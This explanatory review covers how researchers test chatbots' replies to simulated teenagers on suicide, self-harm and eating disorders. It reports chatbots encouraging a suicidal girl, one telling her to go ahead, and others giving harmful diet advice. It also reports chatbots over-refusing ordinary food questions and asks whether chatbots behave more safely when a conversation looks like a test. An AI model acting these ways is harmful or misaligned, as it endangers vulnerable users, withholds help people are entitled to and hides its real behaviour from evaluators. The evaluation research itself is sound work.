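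Memory of earlier conversations could make a chatbot's answers safer or less safe. A chatbot that remembers a girl's earlier remarks about food might connect them with a new question about exercise. It might also treat a warning sign as normal because she has often talked about herself that way. SAFE-Teen and SIM-VAIL can't show which happens, because every conversation began with no memory of the user. To measure the effect, testers could send the same message from accounts with different histories, though preparing those accounts would take weeks.

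### Can a chatbot tell that it is being tested?

Companies test their chatbots before release, so a chatbot might learn to behave more carefully when a conversation resembles a test. Simulated minors could make a test easy to recognize by bringing up a crisis at once, staying on the subject and writing in the style of a familiar language model. If the chatbot behaved more safely as a result, the test would understate the danger to real children.

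SIM-VAIL provides a little evidence on this. According to the *Peer Review File*, the researchers found no example of a chatbot recognising that it was in an automated test. This suggests that the chatbots did not voice suspicion, but a chatbot could respond to the clues without mentioning them. The result also applies only to the nine models in the study, and newer versions have since replaced most of them.

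The study doesn't show whether chatbots answer differently when a conversation looks like a test, because it didn't compare test-like conversations with natural ones. Researchers could copy a conversation, as in SAFE-Teen, and make the user's next message sound artificial in one copy and natural in the other while keeping its meaning the same. They could also check the chatbots' saved reasoning for signs that they had guessed the teenager wasn't real. Mock and colleagues used that reasoning to check whether chatbots had noticed a risk or realised that the user was a teenager.

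## What this means for findings on self-harm and suicide

### A suicidal wish that never mentions suicide

Only one of the six proposals in Clark's study concerned suicide, and it didn't use the word. In it, the depressed girl wanted to cross over within the next few days and join her AI friends "in eternity". Three chatbots supported her, including both companion apps in the sample, Nomi and Replika. One of those apps described a place where it and the girl could be together without pain.

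The chatbots had plenty of other clues, since Clark had already told them that the girl was depressed, had stopped her medication and therapy, had cut off her friends and family, and had urges to hurt herself. He reports that all ten reacted immediately when he raised suicide or violence explicitly. He didn't score those exchanges, so he observed but didn't measure the difference between their responses to open and veiled statements, though he tested the same chatbots both ways.

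This is good evidence that such failures can happen, since in 2025 chatbots that a child could easily reach encouraged a suicidal wish from a user who had given her age as 15. It is very weak evidence of how often they happen. Clark chose the ten chatbots for convenience, to cover several types, and the girl had only one conversation with each. Even if he had picked them at random, three failures in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

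A chatbot that hadn't understood the girl might have given a vague reply and moved on if Clark hadn't pressed for a clear answer. That would have been a missed risk. Because Clark made it approve or object, the same misunderstanding led to harmful help.

"Eternity" may be ambiguous on an app where people write stories. The donated logs are full of fiction, and another user might type the same line as part of a fantasy plot. Given this girl's history, that hardly excuses the three chatbots, because they could have asked what she meant. But nobody knows how often such a line comes from a suicidal child rather than someone writing a story.

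### Companions and general assistants

Brewster and colleagues provide the strongest early evidence for a comparison claim. One of them posed as three teenagers with each of 25 chatbots, disclosing suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and substance use. Fifteen of the chatbots were companions, which play a friend, partner or fictional character, and ten were general assistants. The paediatricians who rated the 75 conversations gave the two groups very different scores.

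| Rating | General assistants | Companions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 83% | 22% |
| Empathetic | 93% | 42% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |

Only 25 of the conversations were about suicidal thoughts, but the ratings were similar in all three scenarios. The conversations also aren't independent, because each chatbot had three of them. Even if each chatbot did equally well or badly in all three, the 61-point gap in appropriate replies would have a margin of error of about 31 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

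Unrealistic personas are a more serious worry because they may not affect both groups equally. A teenager might confide in a companion after months of role-play, whereas Brewster sent standardised prompts to a character he had not talked to before. This could make the measured gap between the groups too large or too small. But only an enormous distortion would reverse it, and a later study with a different method found a gap in the same direction.

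Liao and colleagues tested companion apps and general chatbots between May and July 2026. When the two simulated teenagers had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps averaged 10.6 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, compared with 4.2 for the general chatbots. The companion apps also did far less to refer users to crisis support.

Grok 4.3 was the one clear exception. It is a general chatbot, but 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five harmful instances, a rate between those of Replika and a "best friend" character on Character.AI. Yet it recognised the user's risk in 85% of conversations. A chatbot's category and its ability to notice a crisis are therefore only rough guides to its safety.

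Brewster's overall result, that 47% of conversations were appropriate, is a much weaker guide to teenagers' experience because it counts every chatbot equally. The median general assistant in the sample had 152 million visits a month, while the median companion had 1.8 million. If a hypothetical 90% of teenagers' crisis conversations took place on general assistants, the overall rate of appropriate conversations would be 77%.

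In Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, Brewster cautions that his team didn't compare the chatbots with clinicians, which makes it hard to generalise about quality. The article also describes a chatbot that told the suicidal persona to go ahead because it had no interest in her life. Julian De Freitas, a Harvard researcher who wasn't involved, asks whether the average teenager is at risk or whether such replies are extreme exceptions. Brewster's study can't show which, but one such reply is enough to show that a chatbot can fail a teenager who has spoken plainly.

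### Signs that an explicit script leaves out

SAFE-Teen scores responses to teenagers who mention suicide separately from responses to those who only show signs of it. The failure rate on indirect signs was 52%, and the teen-aware prompt didn't change it. Mock and colleagues also found that in scenarios where self-harm came up, the rate of failure to respond properly stayed close to 75%.

The 75% figure appears to come from a criterion that requires the chatbot to check for both suicidal intent and injury after recent self-harm. A chatbot that checks for only one fails. It could sympathise, give a helpline number and suggest telling a parent, and still fail because it never asked whether the teenager was hurt. A separate criterion covers chatbots that encourage self-harm or help to hide it, so the 75% mostly reflects failures to make these checks.

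The 52% and 75% count a scenario as failed if the chatbot failed any one of its nine or so variants, so the share of conversations that went wrong could be much lower. If the variants failed independently, about 8% and 14% of conversations would have gone wrong. If a chatbot that failed one variant always failed the rest, the rates per conversation would be 52% and 75%. The true rates are probably well above 8% and 14%, because the variants of a scenario share an opening message and often much of the conversation after it.

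The prompt made no difference to indirect suicide risk, probably because it told chatbots to send teenagers in immediate danger to emergency or crisis support, which helps only if the chatbot identifies the danger. In 30% of cases, the chatbots' saved reasoning mentioned a warning sign from the opening message but didn't treat it as a risk.

A test built on explicit statements can't show whether a chatbot misses indirect signs of suicide risk. The criterion for indirect risk applies only when the teenager has not mentioned suicide, so a chatbot can't fail it with a persona who mentions suicide in her first message. The self-harm persona in "Fake Friend", who makes short and mostly direct requests, was designed to find a different fault.

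Tests that use explicit requests can also stop showing differences between chatbots. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) repeated an older set of blatantly unsafe requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each responded safely all 2,000 times. These models are older than those in SAFE-Teen, but their perfect scores don't show how they would respond to a girl who hints at self-harm or suicide.

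### Which way the errors run

For self-harm, the idea that blunt requests inflate harmful help is mostly an inference. The increases that Mock and colleagues report when a teenager pushes back don't include self-harm. Some indirect support comes from Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind Ash, a mental health chatbot. Ash gave direct answers to 11% of suicide-related test questions. In 20,000 real conversations, clinicians confirmed only three in which a user disclosed self-harm and received no crisis resources.

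The first result counts answers to risky questions and the second counts missing helplines, so they aren't on the same scale. The real conversations also had an extra safety system that the test left out, and most of them weren't about self-harm. The study didn't look at minors. It is consistent with the view that tests exaggerate the danger, but it can't show by how much.

The related idea that blunt statements make a chatbot look better at detecting risk has more direct support, though it doesn't hold for every product. Liao and colleagues compared simulated users who had suicidal thoughts with simulated users who had an explicit plan. With GPT-5.5, the share of conversations containing at least five harmful instances fell from 23% to 10% when there was a plan. With Replika, the average number of harmful instances tripled, from 6 to 18. A test made only of explicit plans would therefore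 make GPT-5.5 look safer than it is and Replika look less safe. Most of the simulated users were adults, and the researchers warn that the model scoring the conversations may detect harm more readily when the crisis is explicit.

Measurements support part of the argument about neat, complete disclosures. The chatbots in SAFE-Teen treated a warning sign as a safety concern more often after a full disclosure than after a partial one. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots messages that contained all the clinical facts and typically ran to more than 500 words. The chatbots rated only 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies as less than an emergency.

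Even then, the chatbots often recognized that someone was deteriorating badly but wrongly chose a less urgent rating because the message contained no active suicidal intent, current violence or other standard marker of an emergency. They seem to rely heavily on statements that a teenager who only hints at the problem leaves out.

The other part of the argument is inferred. Tests overstate how well chatbots recognise risk only if simulated teenagers disclose it more clearly than real ones do. The best evidence that they do compares simulated adults with counselling clients, so it may not apply to a 14-year-old typing to a chatbot.

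Short tests can miss a slow decline in crisis detection over a conversation. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored several GPT models on this over ten turns. In a conversation with a lonely retiree who was growing dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini both scored 10.0 on the first turn. GPT-4o fell to 4.0 on the eighth, while GPT-5-mini dropped only to 9.87.

The length of the conversation may not have caused the drop. The first score was perfect because there was no crisis to detect yet, and the ambiguous signs came later. Under either explanation, a tester who stopped early would have missed the problem, but the right fix for the chatbot depends on which one is correct. The newer model hardly had the problem, so such findings can become outdated quickly.

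Anything that develops over more than one conversation is still guesswork. SAFE-Teen stops after 20 exchanges. Liao and colleagues also chose 20 turns, because most of their trial conversations had settled into a pattern by about the fifteenth. They may have settled because the model playing the user has a short profile and eventually runs out of new material. A real teenager can come back the next night with something new to talk about.

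### False alarms

A teenager who fails a maths test might type "im literally going to die". A chatbot that responds with a suicide hotline has made the opposite mistake from the ones above, and most tests on suicide can't detect it. If every persona in a test is at risk, a chatbot that treats every user as suicidal gets a perfect score for recognising risk.

None of SAFE-Teen's 22 criteria penalizes a chatbot for treating a harmless remark as a crisis. Liao and colleagues use a framework that starts with a stage where the user is at no risk, but all 960 of their conversations belong to the two suicidal stages. Simulated teenagers are also poorly suited to testing for such overreactions, since language models playing teenagers in the bullying study almost never joked.

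False alarms matter because most conversations don't involve suicide. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 conversations with teenagers involve a real risk. A chatbot flags 90 of them, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. Of its 585 alarms, 495 (85%) are false. A test with only at-risk personas would show the 90% success rate but none of the false alarms.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots lean towards caution when judging urgency. Of the 786 wrong ratings in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 97% were too urgent. The chatbots were right about only 20% of the intermediate cases, in which the person should see someone within a week. Clinicians found the cases hard too, and two of them rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. The study shows that chatbots may send people to a doctor sooner than necessary. But it doesn't show how they would interpret a joke,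 because every case described a psychiatric or behavioural problem and the chatbots were told that they were doing psychiatric triage.

Caution can also be mistaken for safety. Stamatis and colleagues used some suicide-related questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk. The three GPT-5 models answered all of these directly, while Ash did so 5% of the time. Ash may have said something useful instead, and a mental health service might reasonably want to know why someone is asking. But a test that counted only harmful answers would not show whether Ash was turning away people with innocent questions.

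The same study suggests that models can flag risk where clinicians find none. In the first 10,000 real conversations, a language model flagged 276 as possibly involving suicide or self-harm that Ash's own detector had not flagged. Psychologists found no such content in 231 (84%) of them. The 276 exclude conversations that the detector had also flagged, so the model's overall false-alarm rate was probably lower. For the second 10,000, the researchers reviewed a conversation only if the model had flagged it in at least three of four attempts, and the share of false alarms among conversations the detector had not flagged fell to 49%.

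Software that monitors pupils' school accounts gives a rough idea of how a detector performs on ordinary teenagers. WUSF (2025) reports that in Lawrence, Kansas, nearly two-thirds of 1,200 alerts over ten months were false alarms, including more than 200 homework assignments. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that some pupils have been arrested over jokes that such systems misclassified. These programs aren't chatbots, and they look for other dangers as well as self-harm, so their false alarm rate doesn't carry over to chatbots.

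People disagree about how much harm a chatbot's false alarm does. Stamatis and colleagues think it does much less than one in a clinic, which can put someone in hospital. That is plausible if the chatbot only displays a phone number, but less convincing if it can alert a teenager's parent, because one misread joke may teach her to keep a later, serious remark to herself. Testers could measure the problem by pairing each at-risk persona with one who uses similar words but isn't at risk, and reporting how often the chatbot treats both as a crisis.

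### What clinicians still don't know

Much of the worry about hints assumes that teenagers rarely state suicidal thoughts outright. Zuromski and colleagues, who work at the American crisis service Crisis Text Line, say that adolescents characteristically use indirect language and disclose gradually. When discussing chatbots, they cite two works for this, both tests in which researchers wrote messages to sound like teenagers. The belief may well be true, and clinicians have other reasons to hold it, but these tests can't confirm it because their designers assumed it.

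According to the review, clinicians don't know what prompts young people to tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, whether they first test it by mentioning something less serious, or how their conversations differ from adults'. Without this information, testers can't say what mix of hints and plain statements a realistic test should contain.

No study has followed young people over time to see whether using a chatbot makes suicidal thoughts more or less likely, or whether it delays treatment. A warm reply might keep a girl safe for the night, or it might persuade her that she has had all the help she needs. In one survey, 3% of adult students who used an AI companion said it had stopped them from attempting suicide, but the reviewers found nothing comparable for minors.

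The scoring is also uncertain. Testers generally reward a chatbot for showing empathy and suggesting outside help, which is roughly what human crisis services do. Research suggests that text-based services reduce distress in the short term and that young people find them helpful, but there isn't enough evidence to tell whether they reduce suicidal thoughts or attempts. Meeting every criterion therefore wouldn't show that a chatbot had made a child safer.

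A common failure in SAFE-Teen was that chatbots stopped suggesting support because the teenager had said no. Zuromski and colleagues point to research that didn't involve chatbots, in which gently questioning people's reluctance made them more likely to use crisis services. No one has tested whether a chatbot can do the same with a 14-year-old, or whether it can tell when the teenager is afraid of the parent it recommends talking to.

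## What this means for findings on eating disorders

A remark about wanting to die is worrying whoever makes it, but most teenagers who ask about healthy breakfasts can safely follow ordinary advice. A girl with anorexia, an illness in which people restrict their food and fear gaining weight, may treat the same advice as a rule she must never break. Testers who study eating disorders therefore have to imitate a user who may show no distress and judge whether a normal-sounding answer would have harmed her.

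### Advice that harms only some of the people who ask

In *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates who specialise in eating disorders. Christine Peat, founding director of the National Center of Excellence for Eating Disorders, described someone asking ChatGPT how to lose weight and getting an answer based on official guidance. The chatbot cannot tell whether that person already has disordered eating. Brittany Matheson, a clinical assistant professor at Stanford, said a doughnut might be a bad breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest one for someone with anorexia. Her colleague Nandini Datta warned that casual dieting can quickly turn into extreme restriction in children and adolescents.

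This complicates the argument from identical input, because an adult tester must also decide whether an answer was harmful, and that can depend on a fact about the user that the message doesn't contain. A chatbot still gives the tester and a child the same range of answers to the same message.

Suppose a share *v* of the people who send a message are vulnerable, and a share *g* of the chatbot's answers contain general advice that would harm only them. If nothing in the input distinguishes the vulnerable people from the others, the share of exchanges that do harm is *v* × *g*. A tester who gives the persona an eating disorder sets *v* to 1. As a hypothetical example, if the chatbot gives such advice 80% of the time and 5% of the people asking are vulnerable, the tester would measure a failure rate of 80%, while the true rate would be 4%. If the tester had imagined a healthy girl sending the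 same words, they would have found no failures.

A chatbot can do better than either answering a question about calories or refusing to answer it. Savannah Erwin, another of the experts, said that clinicians often respond to the worry behind such a question instead. Testers who record only whether the chatbot gave diet advice would not credit it for responding this way.

### A disorder that a young person may value and hide

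Clinicians call anorexia *egosyntonic*, meaning that it fits the person's own goals and sense of who they are. According to *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia*, people with the illness rarely seek treatment themselves, and friends or relatives often have to bring them. In *Perspectives on barriers to treatment engagement of people with eating disorder symptoms*, a survey of people who had never had treatment, about a fifth of the responses expressed some attachment to the disorder. Many respondents were adults, but a 17-year-old wrote that if she got help, "it would be taken away from me".

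Some young people with eating disorders don't think they are ill, or are afraid to admit it. The review *Help-seeking attitudes and behaviours among youth with eating disorders* cites a study of students who met the criteria for a disorder, in which those who saw their body image as a problem were 2.71 times as likely as the others to look for help. Young people in other studies thought their behaviour wasn't serious enough for counselling, didn't want anyone to know, or didn't know whom to tell.

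Even indirect disclosure may be the wrong model for some users with eating disorders. A girl who values her eating disorder may be trying to hide it, so any warning signs in her messages would be accidental, whereas a teenager who hints at suicidal thoughts may hope that someone will notice. Common Sense Media's testers imitated something like this concealment when they blamed vomiting on an upset stomach, and Meta AI stopped treating the vomiting as a possible sign of an eating disorder.

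A teenager can also pose as an adult. Erwin gave the example of one who pretends to be a worried parent and asks which behaviours to look out for, so that she can avoid showing them. A test in which every user says she is 14 can't include this case.

### Twenty conversations from an earlier generation of chatbots

Sheen and colleagues made the most direct attempt to study how chatbots answer young people's questions about food and weight. They wrote five styles of script for each of two personas, girls and boys aged 10 to 15.

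| Script style | What the persona said |
|---|---|
| Curious about weight | Asked what "obese" means and whether to lose weight |
| Curious about dieting | Had friends who were dieting and asked whether to join in |
| Worried about weight | Was upset by a comment and pressed for a quick way to lose weight |
| Worried about appearance | Disliked their own body and asked how to look like other people |
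| Possible eating disorder | Was underweight, distrusted parents and doctors, and wanted to lose weight quickly and in secret |

In December 2023 and January 2024, the researchers ran each persona's script once through ChatGPT 3.5 and once through an early Claude model, using separate email accounts. This gave them 20 transcripts. The study is now too old to be used to judge a current chatbot.

The researchers grouped the chatbots' advice into five themes: live a healthy lifestyle, eat healthily, be physically active, seek support and focus on yourself. Much of the advice was sensible. The chatbots discouraged crash diets, sometimes giving the persona's age as the reason, and in every transcript they suggested talking to a trusted adult or a professional. When the personas with a possible eating disorder refused, the chatbots explained how to have a constructive conversation with their parents.

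The chatbots often recommended both a balanced diet and ways to eat less in the same conversation. Some listed commercial diets on request, even after a persona had given their age. They didn't ask for more information before giving advice, and they never referred anyone to a regulated source of help such as Britain's National Health Service.

How much harm a reply can do depends heavily on the user. For example, ChatGPT told a persona with a possible eating disorder that regular exercise "has numerous benefits". That is true, and a doctor might say it to most 15-year-olds, but this persona was already underweight and wanted to lose more weight secretly.

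Two people with experience of eating disorders, both credited as co-authors, helped to finalise the scripts. They also discussed how different readers might interpret the chatbots' advice, and the team used these discussions to develop its categories. They probably improved the analysis more than the realism of the messages. Someone who has been ill can explain why advice about portion sizes might sound like an order, but may not know how a 12-year-old would type the question now. The paper doesn't give the two co-authors' ages or mention any adolescents working on the scripts, and the researchers call the personas relatively simplistic.

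The personas with a possible eating disorder reveal what a real child might conceal. They say that they want to lose weight secretly and don't trust their parents, which are strong warning signs. The chatbots' failure to refer them to specialist help is therefore stronger evidence against those old models, but the scripts don't show how the models would have treated a child who hid these things.

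The study also can't show how often chatbots give each kind of advice or how the chatbots rank against each other. The researchers looked for patterns in the advice without counting them, and one run per script is too few to measure how much the answers vary. They attribute the same quotation about exercise and weight loss to ChatGPT in a table and to Claude in the text.

### What the reading score measures

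Sheen and colleagues checked that their scripts sounded authentic by requiring a Flesch Reading Ease score above 85. The formula is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words).

A higher score means easier reading. The sentence "My friends like to play football after school" has eight words and ten syllables, so it scores 206.835 − 1.015 × 8 − 84.6 × 1.25, or about 93, and passes. The score depends little on who might have written a sentence, as other examples show.

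| Text | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Score | Above 85? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My friends like to play football after school. | 8 | 1.25 | 93 | Yes |
| The bank will not fix the rate on my loan. | 10 | 1.00 | 112 | Yes |
| Everybody in chemistry was literally ignoring me. | 7 | 2.43 | −6 | No |
| Four sentences like the first, with no full stops between them | 32 | 1.25 | 69 | No |

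A complaint about a loan scores higher than the sentence about football. The line about chemistry sounds much more like a teenager but fails badly because of its long words. One such line wouldn't make a whole script fail, but habitually leaving out full stops could, and many teenagers write that way. A tester who edits a script until it passes may therefore make it less realistic.

The formula ignores spelling, and it also can't measure whether the subject would worry a child or whether the child is telling the truth. "I had lunch at school" gets the same score whether or not the girl ate lunch.

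The researchers also required a Flesch–Kincaid level below 4.5, about the level of an American 9- or 10-year-old. This check adds little independent evidence because it uses the same two ratios as the reading-ease formula, with different weights. All ten scripts passed both checks, with reading-ease scores from 88.6 to 100. But the limits were the same for every age, so the simulated 15-year-olds had to write at a primary-school level.

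### What real people ask

Better scripts would need real examples of what young people with eating disorders type, and adults' intuition about what sounds realistic is a poor substitute. The nearest published evidence comes from an online eating-disorder community. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) took 97 posts from the community that asked questions or sought advice and sent them to three models, GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. The study doesn't report the posters' ages, so the posts may come mostly from adults.

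Many of the posts use the community's jargon, and some mention the writer's height or weight. An ordinary question wouldn't contain these clues. In one paraphrased example, the writer uses an abbreviation for a target weight and then asks how to lose weight fast. People wrote these posts for readers who share the jargon, and they might explain more to a chatbot or hide more from it.

Even with these clues, the models gave high-risk answers about twice as often when they saw only the post as when they also saw a short invented profile of the user. Most of these profiles mentioned an eating disorder. In a pilot, the researchers also tried continuing the conversations with simulated users, but these users steered the conversation away from the original question, so the main study used single messages.

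The eating-disorder chatbot JEM has had thousands of real conversations, but the published results don't show what people asked it. Unlike ChatGPT, JEM chooses from prewritten replies and exercises. It ran on the websites of an Australian university and a Canadian eating-disorder charity. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 230 users during the chatbot's first six months in each country.

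| | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 122 | 108 |
| Age range | 13 to 64 | 14 to 43 |
| Average age | 21.0 | 22.8 |
| Thought they might have an eating disorder | 58% | 56% |
| Had trouble finding information elsewhere | 26% | 27% |
| Were curious about the chatbot | 24% | 25% |
| Said that chatbots don't judge | 11% | 11% |
| Weren't ready to speak to a person | 8% | 8% |

The survey doesn't separate the under-18s, so these percentages can't be taken as results for teenagers. Its 230 responses also amount to less than 3% of JEM's 8,194 sessions in the two countries. People who open the chatbot on an eating-disorder website have often begun to suspect a problem, while a girl who thinks she is just being disciplined about food has little reason to go there.

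Even JEM's full logs would be an imperfect guide to ChatGPT, because they would partly record JEM's menu options. Users could choose from menus instead of typing, and when JEM didn't understand a typed message, it told them to use its buttons.

Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* describes a better-known failure, which began with a plainly worded question. Sharon Maxwell, an advocate recovering from long-standing anorexia, asked the National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, Tessa, for its "healthy eating habit tips". Tessa's answers to the public in 2023 included dieting and weight-loss advice, and Sharp and colleagues note that users, not researchers, reported the problem. Maxwell isn't a teenager, and she was already sceptical of the chatbot. But she didn't need to invent a persona, and she had asked many doctors and dietitians the same question over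 the years.

### Newer tests

In May 2026 the American company mpathic released mPACT, a set of tests that includes a benchmark on eating disorders. Clinicians wrote the multi-turn conversations, which include both obvious and subtle signs of risk, and trained clinicians scored the replies. Wang and colleagues describe the eating-disorder scenarios as ranging from mild symptoms to highly vulnerable users. These adult-authored personas draw on more clinical expertise than most, but they don't necessarily represent minors. mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026) gives no ages for the users, and a chatbot praised one of them for a "smart mom move", which suggests that this user was a mother.

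That reply came after the user had casually mentioned a clear sign of disordered eating while talking about a smoothie. GeekWire reports that every model scored lowest on eating disorders, close to a neutral baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall and gave harmful replies least often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in high-risk conversations than in subtle ones. GPT-5.2 was often supportive but also the most likely to give harmful information.

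These results fit the idea that chatbots miss danger when it looks like dieting or self-discipline. They don't prove that chatbots handle eating disorders worse than suicide, because the two benchmarks use different scenarios and one may be harder. mpathic also has a commercial interest, because leading AI companies pay it to improve how their models behave (Axios, *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 2026). The company says it applies the same standards whether or not it works with a model's maker.

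Another test, this one involving a teenager, avoids much of the difficulty over hidden vulnerability. Science News Explores' *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice* describes how researchers asked five popular chatbots for a meal plan for a teenager trying to lose weight. The plans often cut too many calories for a growing adolescent. Such a plan is a bad answer whether or not the user has an eating disorder, so the tester doesn't need to simulate a patient convincingly.

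The request is also believable. ABC 17 News cites a study in which nearly 48% of teenagers aged 16 and over said they had tried to lose weight in the past year. The test is therefore good evidence of what can happen when an ordinary teenager asks directly, but it doesn't show how many teenagers ask a chatbot or follow the plan.

### Which mismatches hide harm

Personas who state their illness probably make chatbots look safer than they are. When Wang and colleagues added a disclosure of an eating disorder to the user's profile, average safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points out of 100. If every persona in a test disclosed the disorder but only one in five real users did, the test would overstate the average safety score by roughly 8 to 11 points.

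*Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper change in one of three small models from 2024. Gemma 2 refused 5% of ordinary requests from users with ordinary goals, but 94% when the user added something risky, such as having anorexia or asking on behalf of a friend with an eating disorder. The prompts didn't mention age.

Refusing can be a poor answer. In one of the study's prompts, a user with anorexia asks whether she can eat butter. The clinician who reviewed a sample of the replies rated every full refusal as safe, but a refusal won't reassure someone frightened of butter that she is allowed to eat it. Tests that score refusals well may therefore miss a failure that matters a good deal in this illness.

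A persona's body size can also affect whether a test finds harm. Wang and colleagues found that answers to the same question scored higher when the profile gave a low body mass index instead of a high one, by about 15 points with Gemma 4 and GLM-5.2 and 25 points with Qwen3.6. The gaps for gender and race were generally under five points. Claude scored the answers and saw the profiles, so some of these differences may come from the scoring. Both of Sheen's personas with a possible eating disorder were underweight. A test with only such personas could miss how badly a chatbot responds to a larger girl who is eating dangerously little.

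Claude also seems to have scored leniently. Compared with a clinician who reviewed part of the sample, it rated the risk lower in 18% of judgments and higher in 7%. With only one clinician, it's hard to know how much of the difference was Claude's error.

Testers are more likely to exaggerate harm when they give every persona an eating disorder and count all general diet advice as a failure. They may also exaggerate it by repeatedly asking how to lose weight fast, as the tester playing Sophie in "Fake Friend" did. Nobody has counted how often young people ask like this, so the size of the error is unknown.

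There is no evidence on whether these chatbots answer the same food question differently when the user is 14. Wang and colleagues based their method on a benchmark for children's safety but didn't vary age. Adding an age to their profiles and sending the same 97 questions again would measure how the models respond to a stated age, though the questions would still come from people of unknown age.

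## How to check simulated minors against real ones

To show that a simulated minor is realistic, testers usually ask adults to rate it. Before Mock and colleagues chose a model to play every teenager in SAFE-Teen, four clinicians read ten conversations, five with each of two candidate models. The clinicians didn't know which model had played which teenager.

| Clinicians' rating | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.4 Mini |
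|---|---|---|
| Very realistic | 7 | 4 |
| Mostly realistic | 5 | 7 |
| Mixed | 0 | 1 |

Terra was chosen, but its 12 ratings cover only five conversations, and a lead of three ratings could easily be luck. The clinicians knew that every teenager was simulated, and no adolescents validated the replies. The set included no real conversations, so nobody could see how a real teenager's messages would have scored.

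KIDBench, a test of how chatbots answer children aged 7 to 11, has the same gap. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) had three annotators read 100 questions from a model playing a child. The annotators gave 70% the top score for child-likeness, found minor problems with 26%, and judged 4% not child-like. The imitation would be excellent if real children's questions also got the top score 70% of the time, but rather poor if they got it 98% of the time.

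### What a realism rating leaves out

Ratings can also drop when clinicians look at more conversations. The mental health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians who read a small set of early conversations generally found the simulated users highly realistic. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) later reported clinicians' ratings of 90 conversations, which weren't specifically about minors. The median score was 4 out of 5 for how realistically the users presented their problems, but 3 for how realistically they communicated. Some clinicians said the simulated users repeated themselves.

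A more serious problem in the same study was that clinicians reading the conversations often couldn't tell how much each user was meant to disclose. The profiles specified low, moderate or high disclosure, but clinicians chose the intended level only 36.5% of the time. Random guesses among three equally common levels would be right 33% of the time. Separate results for "users who hint" could therefore include many users who hadn't hinted. In their disclosure comparisons, Mock and colleagues guarded against this by having another model check the simulated teenager's replies and allowing up to three retries if it hadn't behaved as intended.

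In *VERA-MH* (2026), Belli, Bentley and colleagues ask how realism should be judged. Clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but the researchers think people are usually much more direct with chatbots. A clinician might rate a blunt message as unrealistic because no patient would start a session that way, even if chatbot users often do.

A message can also be plausible without being typical. If a model sends "idk im just tired all the time" in every conversation, any rater would accept it as something a teenager might write, but a test made up of that one message would represent very few teenagers. The police trainees made this mistake with dropped "g"s. Each one was believable, but they dropped far more than the girl they were imitating. Raters can't notice such overuse from one message, or even one conversation, unless they know how often real teenagers write that way.

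A realism rating is therefore more useful for a possibility claim than for a rate claim.

### When teenagers judge the personas

Teenagers have judged personas invented by researchers, though not in a chatbot test. Agha, Park and colleagues (2024) were planning a simulated social network to test safety warnings. In *Tricky vs. Transparent*, they showed ten invented users to 20 Americans aged 13 to 18, in video sessions of one to three teenagers. The teenagers used a shared whiteboard to redesign the four invented users who posed a risk to others.

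| Invented user | What teenagers found unconvincing | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Emily, 15, a bully | Her insults were too mild (8 of 20) | Harsher remarks about people's looks, or kindness in public and cruelty in private |
| Bryan, 17, who asks for personal information | He asked too openly (7 of 20) | A mention of a shared school or interest before the question |
| Kyle, a scam account posing as a 15-year-old | He was obviously fake (11 of 20) | A photo, normal posts and some conversation before the link |
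| Dave, 32, a predator | He didn't build trust (9 of 20), and his job would leave him too little time (8 of 20) | Sympathy and shared problems before any request, and a less demanding job |

The researchers had based these four on storyboards that other teenagers had made about their own experiences online. Thirteen of the 20 still wanted more believable scenarios. Starting from real cases evidently doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour, which matters for chatbot tests that start from clinical cases. No single correction would have fixed all the personas, since Emily's insults needed to be harsher and Bryan's questions subtler.

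Teenagers can be wrong too. The researchers thought some of the teenagers' ideas about Dave were stereotyped, because real predators have all sorts of jobs. The teenagers presumably knew more about 15-year-old bullies than about 32-year-old men. The study shows that teenagers can spot faults adults miss, but none of the personas was a young person seeking help, so it doesn't show which faults teenagers would find in a simulated girl who is hiding an eating disorder.

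An earlier report, *Co-Designing User Personas and Risk Scenarios for Evaluating Adolescent Online Safety Interventions* (Agha, Miu and colleagues, 2023), describes similar sessions with 14 teenagers. Several quotations appear in both papers, so adding the two groups together would probably count some teenagers twice.

### Telling real messages from simulated ones

A stricter test would be to show teenagers two messages on the same subject, one real and one simulated, and ask which is real. Teenagers who can't tell the difference will be right about half the time, which gives the test a baseline that a realism rating lacks.

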